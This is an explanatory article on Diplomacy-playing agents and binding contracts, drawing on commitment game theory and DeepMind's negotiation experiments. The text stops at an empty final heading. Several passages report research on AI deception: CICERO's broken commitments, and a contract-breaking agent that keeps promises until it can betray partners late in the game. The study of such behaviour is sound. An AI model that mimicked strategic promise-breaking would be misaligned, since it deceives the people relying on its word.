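# Game agents that try to win by keeping binding agreements instead of lying

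## Diplomacy, promises and how an agent's strength is measured

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game and, in games with several players, may also negotiate deals. Some agents keep the agreements they make, either because the rules enforce them or because the agent punishes anyone who breaks one. Such an agent may be at a disadvantage, because a rival can do everything it can and also break promises when that helps. But a player known for keeping its word may get deals that a known liar can't. Researchers have studied this trade-off mostly in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of conquest whose rules let players make and break promises freely. They want to know how much keeping promises weakens an agent, and when it helps the agent win.

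### The game

Allan Calhamer finished designing Diplomacy in 1954. The board is a map of Europe before the First World War, divided into 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply center. Each player runs one of seven Great Powers and starts with three supply centers (four for Russia) and an army or fleet for each. The other 12 centers start empty. A player who captures a center may raise another unit, and a player who loses one must remove a unit. Whoever holds 18 centers wins.

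All units have the same strength, and only one can stand in a province. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives a simple example. A Red unit in Burgundy and a Blue unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris. Their strengths are equal, so neither gets in, which players call a bounce. If a second Red unit, in Picardy, gives up its own move to support the unit in Burgundy, Red attacks with a strength of two against Blue's one and takes Paris.

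A unit can also support another player's unit, and this rule gives players a reason to negotiate. Support has to match the move exactly. If an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia, but the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia, the support has no effect. An attack on the supporting unit can also cut its support. In an example from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020), France moves from Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseilles, while Germany tries to enter Burgundy from Munich. France wins two to one. To keep France out, Germany needs Italy to attack Marseilles from Piedmont, which cuts the French support and makes the two armies bounce, so neither enters Burgundy.

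Nobody wins Diplomacy alone against competent opponents. Winning takes 18 centers, and Calhamer (1975), in *Introduction to Diplomacy*, works out how many units a leader can send against each center it still needs. A leader with 9 units needs 9 more centers, so it can send one unit against each, and each has about one defender. With 12 units it can send two against each, and with 14 it can send three and a half. Calhamer expects the final rush at around 14 units, possibly at 12, but not at 9. A player therefore has to grow to three or four times its starting size before it can force its way through, and it needs partners to get there. Because only one player can take 18 centers, those partners tend to become the last obstacle. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes the game as zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always somebody else's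 loss, but describes cooperation as almost essential to victory.

Under the standard rules, players negotiate for thirty minutes before the first turn and fifteen before each later turn. They may talk in private and say anything they like. Then each player secretly writes orders for all their units, and everyone reveals the orders at once. A player who has promised support can't prove that it is coming, and the partner has to commit to a move before finding out. Afterwards everyone can see what each unit did.

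Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), no agreement between players is binding, even a written one. In one of the rulebook's examples of a failed move, the Russian player falsely tells Germany that the army in Prussia will leave, then orders it to hold. This blocks a German army in Berlin and the fleet waiting to move in behind it.

### Press, no-press and cheap talk

Diplomacy players call negotiation "press". The standard game, press Diplomacy, allows free conversation, while no-press Diplomacy forbids all communication. Restricted press, which researchers devised for programs, permits only a fixed set of formal messages, such as an offer of peace or a proposal that two players each make a particular move. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) points out that the legal moves are the same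 with and without press, so talk affects the game only if it leads a player to choose a different move. Experimenters can therefore add negotiation to an agent that plays without it and attribute the change in results to the negotiation.

Players can signal without talking, for example by supporting someone's unit unasked to show goodwill. *DipLLM* (2025) mentions that a player can also order support for a move that can't happen, which has no effect on the board but signals something about the player's priorities. Human game records in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) suggest how much words add to this. Players directed about the same share of their support orders to other powers' units with press (14.4%) and without it (14.7%). By the paper's measure of how much of that support was effective, games with press scored 23.6% and silent games 7.7%. Talk may not explain the whole gap, since different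 people may have played the two kinds of game, but one would expect such a gap because support works only if it matches the other player's order.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and that the sender loses nothing by sending. Everything said in ordinary Diplomacy is cheap talk, but it can still be useful, because two players who want the same coordinated move have reason to believe each other about it. In Calhamer's view, a player is better off with breakable alliances than with none, because some will hold and because a player who makes none invites a pre-emptive attack.

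### Lies, broken promises and agreements that cannot be broken

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a study of people playing against Meta's English-speaking program CICERO, distinguishes lies from broken commitments. A lie is a statement the speaker knows to be false. A player breaks a commitment when it tells another player it will give an order *a*, but *a* is not in *A*, the set of orders it finally gives.

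A player can break a promise without lying, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden and means it. Before writing orders, the German player starts to worry about France and sends the unit to Denmark instead, without telling England. Germany said nothing false at the time, but England may have wasted a unit supporting a move that never came. A mistake in writing orders has the same effect. A player who invents a story about Turkey's plans, on the other hand, has lied without promising anything. Wongkamjan and colleagues still count the unannounced change of plan as deception because it leaves the listener with a false belief. That seems a fair description of the harm, but the two faults need different fixes in an agent's design. A program that never misstates its current plan will still break promises unless it also sticks to the plan or warns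 its partner when the plan changes.

Broken commitments are also easier to measure than lies, because anyone can compare a message with the orders, while a lie depends on what the speaker intended. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players to label every message they sent as true, false or neutral. The researchers had no such labels for CICERO, but they could record the planned moves from which it generated its messages.

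A binding agreement removes both problems for the moves it covers. Ordinary Diplomacy has no binding agreements, so researchers add them, usually as contracts that limit the moves each party may make. In most of this work, a contract covers only the next turn. In one example from Kramár and colleagues, Red may not move its unit from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move its unit from Piedmont to Marseilles, and in return Green must move its unit from Brest to Gascony. Once both have accepted, they can give only orders that fit the contract. The contract restricts nothing else, so Red can attack Green the turn after. Richer protocols than this one would also leave room for players to bluff about which terms they are willing to accept.

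### Where reliability comes from

An agent may keep its agreements because the rules give it no alternative. Neither party then needs to trust the other or remember how the other behaved last time. Both simultaneously give up the option of breaking the agreement, so neither gains an advantage by being less scrupulous.

An agent may also keep agreements because its designers built it that way. The basic negotiating agents of Kramár and colleagues, a team mostly at DeepMind, choose only among orders that their contracts permit, whatever the partner does. When every contract is binding, such an agent is indistinguishable from one that keeps agreements only because the rules force it to. If a partner can break a contract, the agent still keeps its side but is no longer protected by the partner's promise.

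Calhamer describes a human version of such an agent, the "alliance player", who will never break an alliance. An ally of this player can leave their common border undefended and send every unit to another front. But the alliance player may also do nothing while a neighbor grows stronger, and then be defeated when that neighbor attacks. Calhamer contrasts the alliance player with the "balance-of-power player", who usually keeps alliances but will break one to stop somebody from winning, or when an ally has foolishly left itself open to a decisive attack.

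The remaining source of reliability is fear of punishment, which varies with the position on the board. Calhamer recommends pacts in which two players stay out of certain provinces along their frontier, preferably ones without supply centers. These pacts tend to last because a player who breaks one captures nothing on the first move, and the victim can respond to each move. In the same essay, he advises players to betray an ally only when they can overwhelm it and so prevent retaliation. Until its partner becomes too weak to retaliate, an agent that follows this advice can look exactly like one that would never break a promise. When DeepMind's researchers tuned a contract-breaking agent against agents that punish breaches, it kept nearly all its contracts and broke the few others late in the game.

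### The win-rate ratio

In their main experiments, Kramár and colleagues fill the seven seats with agents of two types, *k* of the first and 7 − *k* of the second, and play 10,000 games for each value of *k* from 1 to 6. They then divide the average win rate of the first type by that of the second to get the win-rate ratio, *r*. If *r* is 2, an agent of the first type wins twice as often as an agent of the second type at the same table.

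A ratio doesn't show how often anybody wins, but if the seven win rates sum to one, the conversion is short. Let each agent of the second type win a share *w*. Each agent of the first type then wins *rw*, and

*k* · *rw* + (7 − *k*) · *w* = 1.

Solving for *w* gives 1 / (*kr* + 7 − *k*) for each agent of the second type, and therefore *r* / (*kr* + 7 − *k*) for each of the *k* agents of the first type. With *r* = 1, every agent wins 1/7 of the time, or 14.3%. That figure is an average across countries that are not equally easy to play. According to Calhamer, among unsophisticated players Turkey, which has two neighbors, does best and Germany, which has five, does worst. Anthony and colleagues deal with this by assigning the tested agent a random country in each game.

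A game can end without a winner, so the shares may not sum to one. Anthony and colleagues ensure that they do by giving each of the *n* survivors 1/*n* of a point when time runs out. If experimenters count only outright wins, the formula gives shares of the games that had a winner.

If *r* = 2 and *k* = 1, the single favored agent wins 2 / (2 + 6) = 25% of the games, and each of the other six wins 12.5%. If the ratio stays at 2 but six of the seven agents are of the favored type, each of those six wins 2 / (12 + 1) = 15.4%, barely more than an average player, and the seventh wins 7.7%.

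| Ratio *r* | Favored agents *k* | Share of each favored agent | Share of each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 6 | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 6 | 15.8% | 5.3% |

When six agents share an advantage, they can take wins only from the seventh player. Even if that player never won, each of the six would win 1/6 of the games, or 16.7%, which is 2.4 percentage points above average. A large ratio at *k* = 6 therefore mostly measures how badly the seventh player does.

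Anthony and colleagues' results for silent agents show how much the two measures, score ratio and points above average, can differ. Their strongest new agent scored 19.4% when it played alone against six copies of an older program, DipNet. That was only about 1.4 times each DipNet's score, but five points above average. When a lone DipNet played against six agents trained by the new method, it scored 0.8%. Each new agent scored about 21 times as much as DipNet, but just over two points above average. The ratio of 21 is uncertain because the scores are accurate to within half a point either way, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 13 to 55.

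The ratio also can't show whether all seven players gain from a habit. Suppose a habit gives *r* = 2 in every mixture. The first agent to adopt it goes from 14.3% to 25%, and each of the other six drops to 12.5%. Those six then have a reason to adopt it too, and once they all do, everyone is back at 14.3%. This holds whether the habit is breaking promises or keeping them.

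## What game theory says about winning by commitment

An agent that can't break its word has fewer moves to choose from than one that can. This restriction could only hurt in a one-player puzzle, but it can help when there are other players, because they choose their moves by guessing what the agent will do. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this point. Schelling (1956) describes it as a paradox in *An Essay on Bargaining*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

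In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he won't pay it, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept. The buyer has improved his position by making some of his own options worse. This fails if the seller doesn't know about the bet or can pay the third party a little to cancel it. It also fails if the seller has already committed to $19,000, because then there is no sale.

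Unlike the bet, which works against the seller, a promise works in the other party's favor, but it can also benefit whoever makes it. Schelling points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because few people would lend money to a firm that nobody could sue. In his account, an agreement needs an enforceable promise whenever it leaves somebody an incentive to cheat, and if both parties move at the same time, both must be able to make one. Diplomacy players reveal their orders simultaneously, so their agreements need enforceable promises from both sides.

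### A promise with a condition attached

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of an agreement that leaves an incentive to cheat. Red and Green each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Red's payoff and the second is Green's.

| | Green cooperates | Green defects |
|---|---|---|
| Red cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Red defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

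If Green cooperates, Red gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Green defects, Red gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Red therefore does better by defecting either way, and so does Green. They end up with 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

Suppose Red binds itself to cooperate whatever Green does, and proves this to Green. Green now gets 2 if it cooperates and 3 if it defects, so it defects. Red gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it would have had without the promise. Green believed the promise, but had no incentive to cooperate because Red would cooperate either way.

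A contract that takes effect only if both players sign it avoids this. If both sign, both must cooperate. If either refuses, neither is bound, and both defect. When Green signs, Red gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing. When Green refuses, Red gets 1 whether or not it signs. Red can therefore sign without trusting Green.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, describe a divorce in which each spouse may either act alone or hire a lawyer, and each lawyer knows what type the other one is. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everybody else. With the payoffs above, Red's results are:

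| Red's choice | Green hires a flexible lawyer | Green hires a tough lawyer | Green cooperates alone | Green defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect alone | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The flexible lawyer never does worse than any other choice, and two flexible lawyers get their clients 2 each. But in the third column, a flexible lawyer defects against a spouse who is committed to cooperating unconditionally, and takes 3.

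Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. If two retailers both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each commitment depend only on the other player's commitment, not on the resulting action. Each advertisement then has to set a price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

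With that rule in place, they prove the commitment folk theorem, which applies to any game with two players and finitely many moves. Each player has a floor, the lowest payoff to which the other can hold it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the floor is 1. The theorem states that each such game has a set of conditional commitments with which the players can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each of them at least its floor. In equilibrium, neither player could gain by changing only its own commitment. Players remain free not to commit at all. With more than two players, the result still holds if those who punish a defector can coordinate the punishment.

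The theorem relies on strong assumptions: both players know the game and its payoffs, each commitment responds reliably to the other, and nobody can back out afterwards. It also allows unfair agreements. Suppose a contract makes Red cooperate and lets Green toss a coin between cooperating and defecting. Red gets 2 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 1, while Green averages 2.5. Red would get no more by refusing, so this contract is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is another, since neither player gains by being the only one to sign.

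Many contracts are possible, so the players have to choose the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real estate office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same sheet. They expect cheap talk, meaning conversation that binds nobody, to solve most of this problem, so it is useful even to players who have binding contracts.

### Programs that read each other

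Software can make a conditional commitment without a lawyer or a court. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models games in which players submit programs instead of moves, and each program can read the others' text. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls such a set of programs a program equilibrium.

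The same idea works with any number of players. The program contains an agreed move for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. If player *i*'s program text differs from the rest, all the others choose the moves that hold *i* to its floor. Tennenholtz proves that players can reach any payoffs from separate randomizing this way, as long as the payoffs are at or above the floors. In one game that Kalai and colleagues analyze, an equal split gives two players at most 3⅛ each if they randomize separately, but 5 each if they use a shared lottery.

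These results need programs that always halt, and each player must be sure that the program it read is the one that runs. Comparing texts is also fragile, since two programs that behave identically count as different if one contains an extra line. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers a simple program that doesn't depend on exact copies, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that run the opponent's program to find out what it does. A program called FairBot instead reasons about the opponent's behavior. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two FairBots can provably cooperate without checking that they are copies, and that no opponent can exploit them. Even so, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that mutual defection remains an equilibrium among programs.

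Writing a program that understands another program is hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. Analyzing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found, by contrast, that language models asked to write such programs included code that parsed the opponent's program and adapted to it.

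Both folk theorems also assume that the players have no private information about the game. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves a folk theorem for players who do have private information, by letting them commit to reveal it under certain conditions. In Diplomacy, all players can see the whole board, but they can't see each other's plans or inspect each other's programs. In the contract experiments, the rules of the game enforce agreements, so players don't need to inspect each other's programs.

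### When only one player can win

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation raises the total payoff from 2 to 4, and the players can share the gain. In a game with one winner, if each player's payoff is its chance of winning, the payoffs always add up to one, so cooperation can't raise the total. With two players, a contract that raises one player's chance must lower the other's, so they have nothing to agree on. With three or more, two players can both gain, but only by lowering someone else's chance.

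Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, show that such a pair can face a problem much like the Prisoner's Dilemma. They start from the usual definition of a social dilemma between two players. Let *R* be what each gets if both cooperate, *P* what each gets if both defect, *T* what a defector gets against a cooperator, and *S* what that cooperator gets. The game is a social dilemma if *R* > *P* and *R* > *S*, and if at least one temptation to defect exists:

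- greed, *T* > *R*: defecting against a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it;
- fear, *P* > *S*: if the other player defects, it is better to have defected too.

The dilemma is strict if 2*R* > *T* + *S*, which means the pair also does better by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. The Prisoner's Dilemma above has both greed and fear, and it is strict because 2*R* is 4 and *T* + *S* is 3. An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma between two players of a larger game whose total payoff is fixed, when all the other players' strategies are held constant.

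Hughes and colleagues illustrate it with two small games. Red, Green and Blue each choose 0 or 1, and if all three choose the same number, each gets 1/3. In Matching, a player who chooses differently from the other two gets nothing, and the other two get 1/2 each. In Odd One Out, that player takes everything. Suppose Blue always plays 0. The payoffs, in the order Red, Green, Blue, are then:

| Red | Green | Matching | Odd One Out |
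|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

In Matching, Red and Green cooperate by both playing 1, which leaves Blue with nothing. If Red keeps to this and Green doesn't, Red gets nothing and Green still gets 1/2, so Green gains nothing by cheating. The dilemma comes entirely from fear, since a player who isn't sure of its partner can play 0 and be certain of at least 1/3. Even an unenforced promise might be enough to get them to cooperate here, because neither player has a reason to break it.

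Once Blue commits unconditionally to 0 in Odd One Out, the other two players face a dilemma in which cooperating means playing 0. If both do so, they get 1/3 each. If Green alone switches to 1, it wins everything, tripling its payoff. If both switch, both get nothing and Blue wins. This dilemma comes from greed, and an unenforced promise does little against it. Blue can therefore win outright just by making the kind of promise that ruins a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as the other two fail to agree.

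Programs that learn by trial and error do fail. Hughes and colleagues trained pairs of learners that gradually shift toward whichever moves score higher, alongside a third player that never changed its move. In Matching, both learned to copy the third player and got 1/3 each instead of 1/2, unless they started at the best solution. In Odd One Out, learning led both toward never copying the third player, which left them with nothing.

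In Odd One Out, a contract could do better than having Red and Green both play 0. If they always play different numbers, Blue always matches one of them and can't win. They can toss a coin to decide who plays which number, and get 1/2 each. Without a shared coin, the best they can do while following the same strategy is to each play 0 three-quarters of the time, which gives them 3/8 each. Kalai and colleagues identified this advantage of a shared lottery, and their proof also shows how two players who distrust each other can run one. Each secretly submits a number and the contract combines the two, so neither player can bias the result alone. The contract still has to bind the loser of the toss, because against a Blue that always plays 0, the loser gets nothing whether it honors the result or spoils it by playing 1, and so has no selfish reason to let its partner win.

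To see how common alliance dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games. In each game, one random number set the share of a player who was alone in choosing 1, and another set the share of a player who was alone in choosing 0. The other two players split the rest. The researchers tried 11 fixed strategies for the third player, from always playing 0 to always playing 1. In 54% of the games, at least one of these strategies produced an alliance dilemma.

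A short calculation explains a figure of that size. If the third player always makes the same move, the other two face a dilemma exactly when both random shares are above 1/3 or both are below it. The problem is greed when both are above, because standing alone then beats an equal split, and fear when both are below. These two cases have probabilities of 4/9 and 1/9, which add up to about 56%. The result therefore describes this family of games, not how often such dilemmas occur in Diplomacy.

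The alliance also gains less if the third player can respond to it. In Matching, a Blue that knew Red and Green would play 1 could play 1 too and recover its 1/3. To keep an advantage, Red and Green would have to toss a coin in secret and both play the result. Blue would then guess right half the time, giving each ally an average of 5/12 and Blue 1/6. If all three players can sign contracts, each is equally likely by symmetry to be left out, so the average share is 1/3 again. The power to commit helps a player most when its rivals lack it, as Hughes and colleagues later found when they let only two of three learners sign contracts in a chip-trading game called Gifting.

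### Paying each other to cooperate

A contract can also change the payoffs while leaving the players free to choose any move. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, study contracts in which agents agree to transfer reward to each other under stated conditions. In one of their examples, a player is fined 1.5 for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used above, and the fine going to the other player, a lone defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1.5 and its victim's rises from 0 to 1.5. If both defect, the fines cancel out and each still gets 1. By cooperating, a player now gets 2 rather than 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector, so both players cooperate.

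Their main theorem concerns games in which agents move repeatedly and can see the full state of the game. Before play, one agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. If the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the agents' total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each agent's plan remains its best choice from every position that could arise, which rules out empty threats. The theorem is stronger than the commitment folk theorem, which allows many bad outcomes as well as good ones.

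They disappear because the other agents accept any contract that leaves them at least as well off as having none, so the proposer can give them just enough to agree and keep the rest. The proposer therefore wants the total to be as large as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can expect 1 without a contract, which is its disagreement value. Red can propose heavy fines for defecting and a payment of 1 from Green to Red. Green still ends up with 1, so it has no reason to refuse, and Red gets 3. The total is the highest possible, and Red takes the entire gain.

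Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) tested the contracts with learning agents in the later journal version of this work, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The tests included single-move games and longer simulations of traffic, pollution management and the use of a common resource. The theorem applies to agents that already play optimally, but learners first have to discover which contracts are worth signing, so the researchers developed a training method to reduce this problem. They also proved that a wider range of contracts leads to higher total reward even when agents see only part of the state.

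Players can also use transfers to share winnings. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate how much of its reward each player would have to give away before cooperation became the best choice. They prefer this to contracts about moves, which may have to specify what everyone does in every possible situation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, one third is enough. A player who defects against a cooperator would then keep only two-thirds of its 3 points, which is the 2 it could have had by cooperating. A player who cooperates against a defector would receive one third of the defector's 3 points, which is the 1 it could have had by defecting. If the players share more than a third, cooperating is strictly better in both cases.

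The theorem doesn't guarantee any player a win in Diplomacy. If the seven players' chances of winning always add up to one, every outcome has the same total, so an outcome in which the proposer loses is just as "socially optimal" as one in which it wins. If a contract needs everyone's agreement, one that raises Red's chances will fail, because it lowers another player's chances and that player will refuse to sign. Red and Green can leave that player out, as they do in Matching, where their joint share rises from 2/3 to 1. But they then face an alliance dilemma again, with outsiders who can react and make contracts of their own. Players also have no currency for compensating each other. They can't hand over a third of a win, so they have to offer support, territory or safety, all of which change who is likely to win.

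### The last turn

If nobody enforces an agreement, players may still keep it because they expect to meet again. This reason fails when everyone knows which meeting will be the last. Suppose Red and Green play the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times. In round ten, both defect because there are no later rounds in which defecting could hurt them. In round nine, both know they will defect in round ten whatever happens, so they gain nothing by cooperating and defect again. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

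An uncertain end changes the result. Let *d* be the probability, after each round, that there will be another. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating expects 2 / (1 − *d*) in total. One who defects now gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round, or 3 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good if

2 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 3 + *d* / (1 − *d*),

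which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. In general the condition is *d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*), so a greater temptation requires a longer future. If a successful betrayal paid 10 instead of 3, *d* would have to be at least 8/9, which means an average of eight more rounds instead of one.

Diplomacy has no fixed last turn under the standard rules, but players can tell when the end is near. Early on, taking an ally's center gains little, and the victim has years to retaliate. Near the end, a betrayal may deliver the eighteenth center, which wins the game and leaves no later turn for punishment. This fits the behavior of DeepMind's contract-breaking agent, which broke its agreements late in the game.

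Enforcing cooperation in only the last round can sustain it in all the earlier ones. Suppose a contract makes both players cooperate in round ten, but only if neither has defected earlier. A player who defects in round nine gets 3 and then 1, a total of 4, the same as it would get by cooperating twice. Defecting in round eight gives 5 over the last three rounds instead of 6. The contract is therefore just enough to remove any gain from defecting in the first nine rounds. An unconditional contract for round ten would not do this, because a player who defected in round nine would still get its partner's cooperation in round ten.

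Repetition allows cooperation but doesn't ensure it, because, as Willis and colleagues note, it adds good equilibria without removing the bad ones. In *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, Rasmusen (1992) proves that equilibrium theory rules out almost no behavior over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Rational players may all keep their promises or all break them, so theory alone can't predict which kind an agent will meet.

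Schelling suggests a way to build trust between people who have none. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they divide the sum into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one payment, and each can stop as soon as the other does. Diplomacy players can do something similar by exchanging minor favors before they rely on each other for a major attack. The method works only if the deal can be divided into small steps, which is hard to do when a player must leave a home center undefended.

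Threats of punishment must also be believable. Schelling observes that once a threat has failed to deter, carrying it out usually doesn't benefit the person who made it. In Diplomacy, a betrayed player who uses its units for revenge may simply help the other five players. It might still take revenge to protect its reputation, but Schelling adds that a reputation requires others to know both what a player promised and what it did. Everyone in Diplomacy sees the orders, but the promises were private, so bystanders may have only the victim's word that there was one. For a reputation to last beyond one game, players must also be able to recognize each other in the next. An agent that plays anonymously against new opponents each time starts every game with no record, however well it behaved before.

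## Experiments in which the rules enforce agreements

Even when the rules enforce every agreement, an agent still has to find agreements that improve its chances. Kramár and colleagues measured how much such agreements help a Diplomacy program. They took DeepMind programs that already played well without communicating and, without any retraining, enabled them to make binding contracts, calling the resulting agents Baseline Negotiators.

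### How the agents choose their moves

The negotiators and the silent agents use the same two neural networks. Both networks learned first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with winning as the reward. Given a board position, the policy network assigns a probability to each set of orders a player might submit, and the value network estimates each player's chance of winning.

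Diplomacy allows between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ combinations of orders in a single turn, so no program can compare them all. The agents instead use a method called Sampled Best Response. An agent draws some candidate plans for its own units from the policy network, and some guesses at what the other six players will order. It works out the position each candidate would lead to under each guess, and uses the value network to estimate its chance of winning from there. Then it submits the candidate with the highest average chance.

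Suppose France compares two plans against three guesses. The bold plan gives France winning chances of 0.18, 0.10 and 0.17, and the cautious plan gives 0.14, 0.13 and 0.15. France chooses the bold plan because it averages 0.15 and the cautious plan averages 0.14. The bold plan does badly only under the second guess, in which Germany attacks. If a contract ruled out that attack, the plan would average 0.175 over the other two guesses. The contract would add 0.025 to France's winning chance, minus whatever France loses by keeping its own promises.

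The search covers only one turn, but the value network's estimates cover the rest of the game. An agent can therefore recognize that a contract for the next turn will help it ten turns later, as long as the benefit is already visible in the next position.

A contract between players *i* and *j* is a pair of sets, (*R*ᵢ, *R*ⱼ), containing the orders each player may still give. To predict what a player will do under a contract, the agent sets the probability of every forbidden plan to zero and scales up the others until they sum to one. If the policy network gives three plans probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the contract forbids the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

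### Offering peace

Kramár and colleagues tested two sets of rules for reaching contracts. Under the simpler one, the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of players has only one possible contract per turn, and it takes effect if both propose it. The experiments used a peace contract, under which neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or stay in a supply center the other owns, or help another unit do so.

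An agent using Restriction Simulation Sampling decides whether to propose peace by estimating its chance of winning twice. It first samples unrestricted orders for all seven players and averages its chance of winning over the resulting positions. It then repeats the calculation with the peace in force, and proposes peace if the second average is higher.

In the second calculation, the agent keeps every order from the first that respects the peace and redraws only those that break it. A sample in which neither party would have attacked the other therefore gives the same result both times, and the difference between the averages comes only from samples in which the peace changes an order. If the agent used two independent sets of samples instead, random differences in what the other five players do could easily hide the effect of the peace.

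Players can't haggle under this protocol because the terms are fixed. A player can make peace with several others in the same turn, and its orders must then satisfy all of those contracts. But the agent evaluates each contract as if nobody else were going to sign one. When France estimates the value of peace with Germany, it ignores the possibility that Germany is also about to make peace with Russia, which would free German units on the eastern border for use elsewhere.

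### Agreeing on exact moves

The Propose-Choose protocol allows much more detailed deals, but only one per player per turn. Each player may first offer one contract to each of the other six. Each player then picks one contract from those it has sent or received, up to twelve in total. A contract becomes binding only if both parties pick it, and it then fixes every order they give that turn. Seven players can form at most three pairs, so at least one player always goes without a partner. An agent that offers a deal that mostly favors itself is likely to lose the partner to another player with a better offer.

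The number of possible contracts between two players is the product of the numbers of plans open to each, so the agents have to sample here too. Their algorithm, Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling, draws many plans for each player and keeps those with the highest weighted sum of both players' winning chances, with less weight on the partner's. Before adding the two chances, it rescales the partner's so that a strong player and a weak one can still find plans that suit both. The agent then considers every combination of the remaining plans, so ten on each side would give 100 possible contracts.

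For each contract, the agent estimates both players' chances of winning by sampling what the other five players might do. It compares these chances with the two disagreement values, which are what each player can expect without a deal between them. The agent first estimates these values by assuming that both players choose their own best plans.

To choose among the contracts, the agent uses the Nash bargaining solution, a formula from game theory. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the two players' winning chances under a deal, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ their disagreement values. The best deal is the one with the highest score

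(*d*₁ − *q*₁) × (*d*₂ − *q*₂),

where any negative gain counts as zero. Without that last rule, a deal that hurt both players would get a positive score, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one.

Suppose Red and Green each have a disagreement value of 0.14 and are considering two deals. The first would give each a 0.17 chance of winning. The second would give Red a 0.20 chance and Green a 0.15 chance.

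| Deal (Red, Green) | Red's gain | Green's gain | Sum of gains | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17, 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.0009 |
| 0.20, 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0006 |

The first deal wins, even though the second has the larger total gain.

Kramár and colleagues give three reasons for using this formula. It never selects a deal if another available deal would be better for both players. If the available deals treat the two players symmetrically, both get the same chance of winning. The choice of units also doesn't affect which deal it selects. If Red's chances were in percent and Green's in fractions, the scores above would be 0.09 and 0.06, and the first deal would still score higher. Balanced terms are also practical, because the other player has to pick the same contract.

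### What a better alternative is worth

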